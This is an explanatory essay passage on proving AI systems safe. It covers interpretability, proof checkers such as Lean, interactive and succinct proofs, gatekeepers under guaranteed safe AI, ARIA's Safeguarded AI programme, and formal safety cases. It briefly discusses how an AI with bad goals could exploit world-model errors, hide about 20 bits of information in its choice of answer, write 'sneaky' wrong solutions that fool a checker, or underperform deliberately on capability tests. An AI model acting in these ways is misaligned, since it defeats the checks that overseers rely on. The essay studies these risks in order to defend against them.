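Both approaches need explanations, and people have found it very hard to explain even tiny networks completely. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32. Gross and colleagues could prove useful bounds for networks with 8,320 parameters because those networks use an unusually simple algorithm, and because proving a bound doesn't require understanding a network completely.

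Some results for large models are more hopeful. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. For Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, he estimated that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In *I Can See Everything*, a review of the claim and the reactions to it, Zvi Mowshowitz considers it an important advance but thinks some of the excitement went too far. A proof also needs more than each neuron's main job. It has to account for the neuron's weaker responses, which can add up across a great many neurons, and leftovers of this kind made the crosscoder bounds vacuous. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that a complete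 account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult.

ARC plans to have a program search for the explanations, so its plan doesn't depend on people understanding anything. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who came back to lead the organisation in 2026, describes the plan as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, and he puts the chances of that at less than even. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan fails, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

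## Small checkers for the outputs of large models

We can often check a network's answer without knowing how the network produced it. If a model factors 8,051 as 83 × 97, one multiplication can check the answer, whether the model has a thousand parameters or a trillion. For some problems, checking an answer also takes far less work than finding it.

### Checking a matrix product

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple example in 1977. Suppose someone gives us three matrices A, B and C, each with n rows and n columns, and claims that AB = C. Instead of multiplying A by B, we pick a list r of n random zeros and ones and test whether

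A(Br) = Cr.

This requires three multiplications of a matrix by a list, each taking about n² steps. If C is correct, the two sides always match. If C is wrong, they match with probability at most one half.

To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has an entry d that isn't zero, say in column j. The corresponding entry of Dr is

d × r_j + (terms that don't involve r_j).

Changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes this total by d, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. The test therefore has at least an even chance of exposing the error. If we repeat it 20 times with fresh random lists, a wrong product passes every round with probability at most 2^(−20), about one in a million. We have to pick the lists after seeing C, because someone who knew them in advance could construct a wrong C that passes.

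For n = 10,000, the ordinary way of multiplying takes a trillion multiplications, while 20 rounds of the test take about six billion steps. Faster ways of multiplying exist, and many researchers expected the best possible one to take almost as few steps as the test. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes a November 2026 preprint in which OpenAI puts the minimum at roughly n^2.25 operations. If that is right, checking a product takes fewer operations than computing it once the matrices are large enough, though the advantage grows only as the fourth root of n. The test saves more work in practice, because the methods people use take many more than n^2.25 operations.

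### A proof that nobody had read

Mathematics provides the most impressive cases, because Lean can check a proof however an AI system found it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the Lean code filled 175,187 files and contained about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

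Lean's kernel, the program that had to check all this, is much smaller. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Floris van Doorn puts it at about 20,000 lines, though he isn't sure of the figure and notes that the kernel has no sharp boundary. At that size, there were about 850 lines of proof for every line of the kernel.

According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), the proof certificate took up 61.6 gigabytes in the form that independent kernels read. The kernel nanoda accepted it in just under 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in a little over three minutes. Maier notes that con-leche also comes with a formal argument that it cannot accept a false proof.

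Most of that length turned out to be unnecessary. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version with about 76,000 lines, as reported in Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis*. That is less than half the length of the original seL4 proof. Volunteers had automatically deleted everything the final theorems didn't use, but this removed only about 8 percent of the code. Sernau worked with Claude to simplify the proof across files and replace some of the arguments, according to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Nobody had to confirm that the changes preserved the original reasoning, because Lean could check the new proof from scratch. The first proof an AI system finds may therefore be hundreds of times longer than necessary.

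### What people still have to check

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposed four questions about any result "verified in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists them: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. Programs can answer the second and third questions, and running several kernels helps with the fourth, but the first requires human judgement.

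For the Riemann hypothesis, this was fairly easy. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics, so Alpöge didn't have to write it. It fits on one line, and people read the definitions behind it. Without a trusted statement, a proof can be badly misleading. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone can redefine the whole numbers in Lean and then "prove" a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something else.

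Honest authors can also write a formal statement that differs from the informal one. OpenAI's formal theorem on matrix multiplication covers only methods that never divide, while its paper allows division. Maier thinks this difference matters little for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems.

The mismatch was greater in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof that was supposed to formalise it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, found that the Lean code often puts stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the paper does. The written proof could therefore be wrong even though the code passes Lean's check. According to the Hindustan Times'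 *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

Proof checkers also can't settle disagreements about whether a theorem is the one people wanted, even when everyone agrees on what it says. OpenAI has proved that a quantum version of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists in a certain mathematical sense. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the official description of the million-dollar prize problem explicitly excludes this sense of "exists" unless the solver also proves further properties.

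Even independently written Lean kernels can share a flaw. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* describes a later kernel bug for which nanoda accepted the same false proof. Carneiro observes that such bugs tend to occur where a developer never considered that something could go wrong, and two developers can overlook the same thing. Lean's public test table now lists 36 kernels, including one in Fortran, although some are variants of each other.

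### Checking a long computation with random questions

A Lean kernel has to check the entire proof. Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, can avoid this. A "prover" with a lot of computing power tries to convince a much weaker "verifier" that a claim is true. The verifier asks random questions and has a tiny chance of being fooled.

Suppose that a logic puzzle has 40 variables, each true or false, and the prover claims that it has no solution. The verifier could try all 2^40 (about a trillion) combinations, but there is a much faster way. It starts by turning the puzzle into a polynomial, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

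not A = 1 − A, A and B = AB, A or B = 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B).

The polynomial equals 1 for every combination that solves the puzzle and 0 for every other combination, so its sum over all combinations is the number of solutions. The prover claims that this sum is 0. All calculations use remainders after division by a prime number p, such as one near 2^61.

In the first round, the prover leaves A as an unknown, adds up the polynomial over all combinations of the other 39 variables, and sends the result, a short polynomial s(A). The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) equals the claimed total. It then picks a random number r below p, and the prover has to show that s(r) is the correct sum when A is r. This claim has the same form as the first but one fewer variable, so they repeat the procedure. After 40 rounds no variables are left, and the verifier evaluates the puzzle's polynomial itself at the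 40 random numbers it picked.

If the puzzle does have a solution, the correct s(A) would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a wrong one. If each variable appears in at most ten of the puzzle's brackets, s(A) has degree at most ten, and a wrong polynomial of that degree can agree with the correct one at no more than ten points. Unless r is one of those points, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. Over all 40 rounds, the chance that the prover passes every check is at most 400/p, less than one in a thousand trillion.

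Unless NP = coNP, some neural networks meet their specification but have no short written proof that they do. In 1990, however, Adi Shamir proved that every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier, and exact verification of ReLU networks is one of those problems. In principle, then, a weak verifier could become almost certain that a network never produces a forbidden output, even when no short written proof exists. But the prover in our example had to add up a trillion terms, and for a puzzle or network with thousands of variables, no known method would let the prover finish in the worst case.

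The prover's task is much easier if the claim concerns a single run of a program. In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published an interactive proof for computations arranged in layers, in which the prover does only moderately more work than the computation itself. Running a neural network on one input is a computation of this kind. (Debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge, is also modelled on interactive proofs, but the judge is usually a person or another model.)

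### Proving which model produced an output

Someone who sends a prompt to a company's server can't see which model answers it, so the company could substitute a cheaper one. A succinct cryptographic proof can show that an output came from running a particular model on a particular prompt.

Two changes turn an interactive proof into a succinct one. First, the prover computes the random questions from its own earlier messages, using a cryptographic function whose results it cannot steer, so no conversation is needed and anyone can check the finished proof later. Second, the company publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, called a commitment. The verifier's final step would otherwise involve all the neural network's weights, but the commitment lets the company prove the result of this step without revealing them or requiring the verifier to read them. The trusted base now includes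 cryptographic assumptions. Proofs of false claims that would pass the check do exist, and the verifier relies on the assumption that nobody has enough computing power to find one.

Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang built such a system, zkLLM, in 2024. For a language model with 13 billion parameters, it produced a proof of under 200 kilobytes in under 15 minutes, and checking the proof took a few seconds. The model's weights take up 26 gigabytes at 16 bits each, over 100,000 times the size of the proof.

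The main obstacle is the time it takes to make the proofs. A modern graphics chip can run a model of that size on a few pages of text in about a second, so the proof takes roughly a thousand times as long as the run. Kimi K3 uses eight times as many parameters for each token, so its proof would take about two hours if proving time grew in proportion. The proof would also have to show that the model used the right 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. These proof systems also calculate with whole numbers, so the proof applies to a rounded version of the model, and the company would have to use that version to produce its answers.

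A succinct proof of this kind shows which model produced an output, not that the output is safe. If the model explains how to build a weapon, the proof confirms that this model gave the explanation. The proof could still be useful in a larger argument. A theorem about a model's behaviour doesn't help users much if they can't tell whether the server runs that model, and a succinct proof could assure them that it does. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) proposes succinct proofs that an output complies with a policy, but these work only for policies that a program can check.

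### Models trained to prove their answers

A model can also learn to supply the proof itself. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum trained a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and convince a simple verifier that its answer was right. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53, and the proof consists of the numbers 1 and −1, because

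1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53.

The verifier checks that 212 − 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Any number that divides both must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53.

Amit and colleagues first trained the model to imitate examples of successful proofs. The model then gave the right answer almost every time, but could prove it only about 60 percent of the time. When the examples also showed the intermediate steps of the calculation, the proof rate rose to about 96 percent. Amit and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own proofs and learns from those the verifier accepts. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses the same idea on a much larger scale, with Lean as the verifier.

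The success rate is an average over inputs like those used in training, and it could be much lower on others. But the verifier's soundness holds for every input and every model, including one trained to deceive. A poorly trained model will therefore fail to give us a proof, but the verifier won't accept a wrong answer from it.

That guarantee disappears if the verifier is itself a neural network. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested this approach in 2024 on school mathematics problems. They trained a large model to write both "helpful" solutions that a smaller model could check and "sneaky" ones that were wrong but designed to be accepted. The smaller model became harder to fool, and people with limited time judged the helpful solutions more accurately. This is encouraging for tasks without a formal specification, but no theorem rules out a wrong solution that both the small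 model and the people would accept.

### Where checking outputs stops working

If we place a sound checker between a model and its users, and let through only answers with valid proofs, every answer that reaches the users meets the specification. As with the clipped table, this argument is short and doesn't depend on what is inside the model. But each proof covers only its own answer, so the checker has to stay in place.

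A checker also needs a formal specification of a correct answer. A program can check a schedule or a route, but nobody can write down exactly what makes medical advice or a summary of a meeting correct. To check an action in the physical world, we would also need a mathematical model of its consequences.

Even a correct answer can do harm. The two prime factors of a 600-digit number are about as easy to check as those of 8,051, but if the larger number is someone's public encryption key, the factors let an attacker read that person's messages.

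## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs that depend on a model of the world

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for proving that an AI system's actions will have acceptable effects in the world. Such a proof needs a mathematical description of how the world responds to the system. If that description is wrong, the system can hurt people even when the proof is valid.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose the most sweeping version of this approach. They argue that proof is people's best tool for controlling machines smarter than themselves, because even a superintelligence can't prove a false theorem and because checking a proof takes little computation. The first reason assumes that the proof checker has no bugs, and Lean's kernel has had some. They start from proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998. Each program comes with a proof that it meets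 a specification, and the computer runs it only if the proof is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this to drones, robots, computer chips and laboratory equipment, with secure hardware that checks for compliance before the device acts.

Suppose terrorists want to use AI to design a virus and drones to spread it. Under this scheme, the design software would produce only designs provably safe for humans, the chips would run only certified programs, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each need a proof of safety before they did anything. The attackers would have to get past all of these checks.

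Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover algorithms and proofs, and AI tools would turn the results into ordinary code. However, nobody knows how to turn most of what a large language model can do into ordinary code. Later versions of the proposal don't depend on this step, because they leave the network as it is and check its proposed actions.

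### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, gave the approach its name and standard form. A guaranteed safe system has three components. The world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier provides a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate can be a proof that harm never happens or an upper bound on the probability of harm.

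Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Component | Weaker levels | Stronger levels |
|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited; 4: models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges; 2: written rules that a black-box AI interprets | 3: formal rules for a few limited properties; 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
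| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc tests; 4: automated attacks | 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A proof reaches the highest level for the world model when it needs no world model, because the property holds in every possible world. The proof that the clipped table's outputs lie between 0 and 1 comes close. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 8 for the verifier the minimum for a strong guarantee. They don't require level 10 for formal proofs, since a small checker can replace a human reader.

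### A gatekeeper for a car

The part of the system that checks proposals is often called a gatekeeper. A small gatekeeper can control a network of any size.

Suppose a large neural network drives a car, and the gatekeeper sits between the network and the pedals. In our world model, the nearest obstacle is d metres ahead and doesn't move. The car's acceleration is at most a, its brakes slow it at a rate of at least b, and the gatekeeper makes a decision every T seconds. The specification is that the car never hits the obstacle.

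A car travelling at speed v needs at most v²/(2b) metres to stop, so it can stop in time if

v²/(2b) ≤ d.

The gatekeeper gives the network control for the next T seconds only if the car could still stop afterwards, even if the network accelerates as hard as possible:

vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b) ≤ d.

The first two terms add up to the farthest distance the car can travel in that time, and the last is the stopping distance from the highest speed it can reach. If the inequality doesn't hold, the gatekeeper brakes.

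The proof is by induction. Suppose the car can stop in time now. If the gatekeeper gives the network control, the inequality ensures that T seconds later the car can still stop in time. If the gatekeeper brakes instead, the car will stop before the obstacle, by assumption. Either way, the car can stop in time at the next decision, and therefore at every later one.

Suppose the car can accelerate at a = 3 and brake at b = 5 metres per second squared, with ten decisions per second. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), it can stop within 40 metres, and the gatekeeper brakes if the gap is less than about 43.2 metres. The network does not appear in the proof, so the proof is the same length whether the network has a thousand parameters or a trillion.

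Engineers have long used this pattern. In a "Simplex" architecture, as *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes it, a verified baseline controller overrides a more advanced one when safety is at risk. Nora Ammann, a co-author of Dalrymple's paper, points out in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that this makes verification much easier, because engineers need to prove only that the baseline controller could still recover after the next step or two, not that the advanced controller will behave well forever.

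The guarantee fails if the network can control the pedals by another route. *Governable AI* (2025) therefore proposes a self-driving car in which the AI can send commands only to a checking module, and only commands that pass the check reach the motors and brakes. Within a single computer, a verified kernel such as seL4 could provide this kind of isolation.

Our gatekeeper also intervenes unnecessarily, because it brakes for a short gap even if the network was about to brake anyway. Rice's theorem makes some excess caution unavoidable in general. Franco and Gershenson add that no finite blacklist can block every program with a given dangerous behaviour. A finite whitelist can, but it also blocks nearly all other programs.

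A subtler weakness of a gatekeeper that checks whole solutions is that the AI can choose among the acceptable ones for its own reasons. If a scheduling problem has a million acceptable answers, the choice between them can carry about 20 bits of hidden information. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is unique. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems have a unique answer unless someone formulates them that way, so she would accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry instead.

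### When the model is wrong

Suppose the road is icy, and the brakes can slow the car by only 1 metre per second squared instead of 5. The gatekeeper still starts braking 43.2 metres from the obstacle, and the car hits it at about 64 km/h. Every step of the proof is still correct, but its assumption about how quickly the brakes can slow the car is false.

A more cautious model, such as one that assumes ice everywhere, would make the guarantee more reliable but the car less useful. The proof would cover dry roads as well as icy ones, since all it assumes about the brakes is a minimum deceleration. But at 72 km/h the gatekeeper would require a clear gap of 208 metres, and with a gap of 43.2 metres it would hold the car to about 32 km/h.

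Doubt about the world model can easily matter more than anything in the proof. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is at most one in a million if the model is adequate, and we are 99 percent confident that it is. If we assume the worst when the model is inadequate, then

P(harm) ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01.

The overall bound on the probability of harm is only about one in a hundred. A better proof hardly helps, because even a proof that harm is impossible under the model would leave the bound at one in a hundred. To get a bound near one in a million, we would need to be about 99.9999 percent confident in the model.

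Harm does not always follow when the world model is wrong. If it followed in only one in a thousand of those cases, the total probability of harm would be about one in 90,000. But the proof covers only the case where the model is right, so we would need other evidence for the one-in-a-thousand figure.

Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar calculation for a system that runs for n steps. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proved policy meets its specification with probability at least

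(1 − ε)^n.

With ten steps per second and an ε of one in a million, this is about 96 percent after an hour and 42 percent after a day. They propose watching for signs that the model is wrong and switching to a backup system when those signs appear. For example, a monitor that measured the car's grip could warn of the ice, but the warning would help only if it came before the car needed to brake. They also suggest letting the AI run for a limited time, after which it stops or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

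These calculations assume that errors in the world model matter only by chance. A capable AI with bad goals might look for them, and a network with the goal of crashing our car could drive towards the ice. A figure like 99 percent is therefore hard to justify, because ordinary driving is poor evidence about a driver who is searching for cases where the model is wrong.

### Dickson's objections

In a 2024 critique of both papers, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas the most important threats involve biology and society, for which nobody has a complete set of rules. Engineers formally verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. Autonomous vehicles also lack a proof that they won't crash.

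Dickson argued that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating the virus and the person's whole body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, specially simplified cell. Even a perfect simulator would need data on the body's initial state, and a map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

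Other threats are hard even to specify. A genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people, so a specification against misinformation can't just require every statement and image to be authentic. A chatbot's developer also doesn't know where its answers will end up, or whose minds the world model would have to represent.

Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. Our gatekeeper doesn't need the temperature of the brakes or the wear on the tyres, only a reliable minimum for how quickly the car slows down. This answers much of the objection about initial conditions, provided someone can establish such limits.

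She applies the same idea to viruses. We could check every protein of a virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, modelling only a tiny patch of the cell's membrane. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, it can't infect people. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann acknowledges that the test is beyond current capabilities. It also wouldn't detect every dangerous sequence, since a gene for a toxin can do harm without infecting anyone.

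Omohundro replies, in a comment on Ammann's post, that engineers can design systems to make a proof possible. For DNA synthesis, he would have a biosafety board draw up a whitelist of permitted sequences. The proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else, so it wouldn't require a model of the human body.

This plan is much more realistic but also more modest. Omohundro writes that he and Tegmark never proposed a system that determines which sequences are safe, but their 2023 paper called for design software whose output was "provably safe for humans". With a whitelist, the board's judgement about biology becomes part of the trusted base.

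Dickson also described supporters of the approach as hoping for failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe objected that this misrepresents Dalrymple's paper, which allows probabilistic specifications and guarantees. The objection is correct, but a bound on the probability of failure depends on the world model just as much as a proof that the failure rate is zero.

Ammann agrees with Dickson that the approach isn't promising for chatbots. She considers natural language too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. The approach is also poorly suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for fields with a solid scientific basis, such as managing electricity grids and supply chains, and argues that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of problems.

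Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, thinks this concedes too much. He complains that supporters cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. He calls the proposal "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. I find no answer to his first complaint in the replies about narrow domains, although protecting a power grid from AI-assisted attacks would be valuable even if chatbots remained unverified.

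Dalrymple and colleagues defend world models more generally by arguing that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But such an AI needs to predict the results of only one successful plan, while a verifier's model has to be right about every action it permits.

Dickson's last objection is that we can't easily tell whether a physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Someone may have built it with a defect or a back door. Ammann listed this among the open problems when she revised the British research programme that grew out of these ideas.

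### What researchers have built

Gatekeepers already work where engineers understand the physics well. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of a gatekeeper program on an F-16 fighter jet. The program supervised a human pilot, but the same method can supervise an AI. The program enforced limits on altitude and g-force, kept the aircraft inside a virtual boundary, and combined these constraints. It changed the pilot's commands only when safety required it, and then as little as possible. According to the paper, it kept the aircraft safe throughout extensive testing.

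It relies on a control barrier function, a quantity that stays at or above zero as long as the system is safe. In our car example, this function is d − v²/(2b). When a system is too complicated for people to find such a function by hand, researchers train a neural network to serve as one and then verify that network.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* applies the gatekeeper idea to AI agents that change the settings of cloud computing systems. Its gate reliably enforces the procedure for approving a change, but the judgement of whether a change makes sense is still probabilistic. The guarantee is weaker when the specification depends on meaning instead of distances and speeds.

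The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, set out to test the broader proposal. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched and Ammann now directs. According to Ammann's May 2026 programme thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers.

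The plan has since changed. ARIA had set aside £18 million for an organisation that would develop the necessary machine learning, but cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected, which meant that many of the capabilities he had planned to pay for would probably arrive anyway. ARIA redirected the money to open-source tools for writing and checking formal models, specifications and proofs.

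ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus. It had hoped the most dangerous AI models might not become openly available, but concluded that rapid progress had proved this wrong. Once anyone can download a powerful model, such as Kimi K3, its developer can't ensure that everyone runs it behind a gatekeeper. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now puts more effort into protecting systems that an AI might attack.

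The change also makes the world model easier to get right, because a proof about software needs a description of a computer rather than of a human body or a society. It has a good precedent in HACMS, an earlier American military programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In 2026, ARIA invited proposals from teams that would build and verify security-critical components, and from others that would try to break them.

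Some work on physical systems continues. A team led by the start-up HASH has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. It is now developing and testing software with industrial partners. Ammann's thesis sets a deadline of the end of 2027 for the whole programme and still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets. AI can now write proofs millions of lines long, which removes one of the main obstacles to such projects, but somebody still has to establish that the equations describe the real grid or patient.

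## Can a safety case be a formal system? The attempts to formalise assurance arguments

Somebody has to argue that the equations in a proof describe the real power grid or patient, and in many industries that argument belongs in a safety case. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have proposed writing safety cases in formal logic so that a program can check them. This works, but it removes only a small part of the doubt, because most of what can go wrong in a safety case lies in its premises. (Much of this research is about "assurance cases", a broader term that also covers properties such as security.)

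### A theory and a proof

A safety case is a single argument, so it corresponds to one proof in a formal system. To formalise it, we state the evidence and assumptions as axioms and then prove from them that the system being assessed is safe enough.

Most safety cases are far from this. Many are diagrams in which arrows connect boxes of English text. A program can check that the arrows connect the right kinds of boxes, but not that one sentence follows from another. For that, we need symbols. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, gives the example "the thrust reversers are inhibited when the aircraft is not on the ground", which becomes something like

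not on_ground → not reversers_enabled.

The conclusion must also follow with certainty. A typical safety case argues that the engineers searched for hazards properly and dealt with every hazard they found, so they have dealt with every hazard. An accident from a hazard that nobody thought of would refute the conclusion without refuting either premise. We can make the conclusion follow by changing the first premise to "the engineers found every hazard", but as Graydon points out, this only moves the uncertainty into the premise.

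Takeyama and Kinoshita (2012), in *Assurance Case as a Proof in a Theory*, wrote a whole assurance case as a formal proof in the language Agda. Their theory contains the case's vocabulary and basic assumptions, so a reader can examine these separately from the reasoning. They also sketched a way to formulate rebuttals, because modern systems change and are often hard to describe exactly.

John Rushby of the research institute SRI International has worked on this idea for longer than most. Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, translated a small example by Michael Holloway of NASA into the language of the proof assistant PVS. The system in the example has three hazards. The main axiom is that if the safety claim is appropriate and the system handles every hazard, the system is safe. No proof can show that the list of hazards is complete, so Rushby ties it to a document:

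good_doc(hazard_doc) → the hazards are exactly H1, H2 and H3.

Reviewers who find the hazard analysis convincing add "good_doc(hazard_doc)" as an axiom. PVS checks the argument in seconds and lists every such judgement the conclusion depends on. Rushby thinks safety cases suit this treatment because their arguments are "large, but simple".

Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) deliberately formalised less in *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle*. They built a standard notation for assurance cases into Isabelle, the proof assistant used for seL4, and tried it on Tokeneer, a system that controls the door to a secure area. One requirement is roughly that the door unlocks only for someone with a valid token and a matching fingerprint, or with a valid authorisation certificate. They proved that a formal model of Tokeneer meets a formal version of this requirement.

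The argument also relies on two claims, made in English without a proof, that the model describes Tokeneer correctly and that the formal requirement means the same as the English one. Nemouchi and colleagues chose not to translate the argument into Isabelle's logic, because that would have left no room for informal reasoning. Isabelle therefore checks that every claim the argument cites exists, and rechecks the proofs after each change, but people have to judge whether the English claims support the conclusion and whether the real program matches the model. Other researchers had found defects in Tokeneer's program, although its developers had used formal methods.

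### Doubts about logic and doubts about the world

Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, divides doubts about a safety case into two kinds. "Logic doubt" is about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and a proof checker can largely eliminate it. "Epistemic doubt" is about whether our knowledge of the system and its surroundings is accurate and complete, which people have to judge.

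As an extreme example, Rushby mentions a formal verification of the ontological argument for the existence of God. The proof is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to look for a fault in the premises or in how the formal conclusion represents the English one.

Some steps in a formalised safety case will rest on a rule that amounts to "because an expert says so", with the expert's reasons attached as a comment. Rushby wants to break these steps into smaller claims that are easier to judge. Like Ammann, he would rather rely on a simple limit, such as a car's maximum stopping distance, than on exact equations. He expects it to be much harder to justify the claim that our knowledge is complete, for example that we have identified all hazards.

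In aviation, such problems appear to matter more than faulty code. According to Rushby, every software-related incident in commercial aircraft up to the time he wrote came from imperfect system requirements or from a mismatch between these and the software requirements.

### A four-premise argument

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model can't carry out some dangerous task. Let T mean that the model can carry out the task, S that it can carry out a particular step of the task, E that it tried its best in a test of that step, and Q that it succeeded at least once in 100 attempts. The premises are

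1. T → S
2. (S and E) → Q
3. E
4. not Q

and the conclusion is "not T".

Premises 2 and 4 imply that S and E can't both be true. E is true by premise 3, so S is false, and by premise 1, T is false too. A program can also check the argument by trying all 16 ways of making the four letters true or false. T is false in the only one that makes every premise true.

The only remaining doubt is about the premises. Premise 4 is the safest, since anyone can read the test records. Premise 1 fails if the model can do the task in a way that avoids the step. Premise 2 fails if the test is harder than the real step, or if the model failed by chance. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of failing all of 100 independent attempts. Premise 3 fails if the model deliberately did badly, or if the testers didn't know how to get its best performance.

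A letter can also change meaning between premises. In premise 1, S might mean that the model can do the step with any tools an attacker could give it, while in premise 2 it means that the model can do the step with the tools in the test. The program accepts the proof because both premises use the same letter. Graydon's example of this mistake is a short program that "proves" the Desert Bank is next to a river, because the Desert Bank is a bank and banks are next to rivers.

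### Does formalisation catch the mistakes people make?

A safety case for a real system typically runs to thousands of pages, and reviewers miss flaws. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found fallacies in all three industrial safety cases they examined for *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. Each case had two reviewers, who differed considerably in the flaws they found.

Rushby cites this result as a reason to use machines, but the details are less favourable to his proposal. Graydon went through the 45 fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues had found and concluded that none of the seven types was strictly formal, meaning detectable from the form of the argument alone:

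| Fallacy | Instances | Why a proof checker can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | The author can add a rule that links unsuitable evidence to the claim |
| Ambiguous language | 10 | The English definition of a symbol can still be ambiguous |
| Omitting key evidence | 5 | The checker doesn't know which evidence matters |
| Red herrings | 5 | The author can add a rule that makes an irrelevant fact count |
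| Hasty generalisation | 4 | The checker can't tell whether a list covers every real case |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | The author can add a rule that permits the conclusion |
| Assuming the whole is like its parts | 2 | The checker doesn't know how the parts interact |

Formalisation does catch other mistakes, such as assuming the conclusion, relying on contradictory premises, or reasoning backwards ("a safe model would pass this test, and the model passed, so it is safe"). Nobody had measured how often these occur in real safety cases or how often human reviewers miss them.

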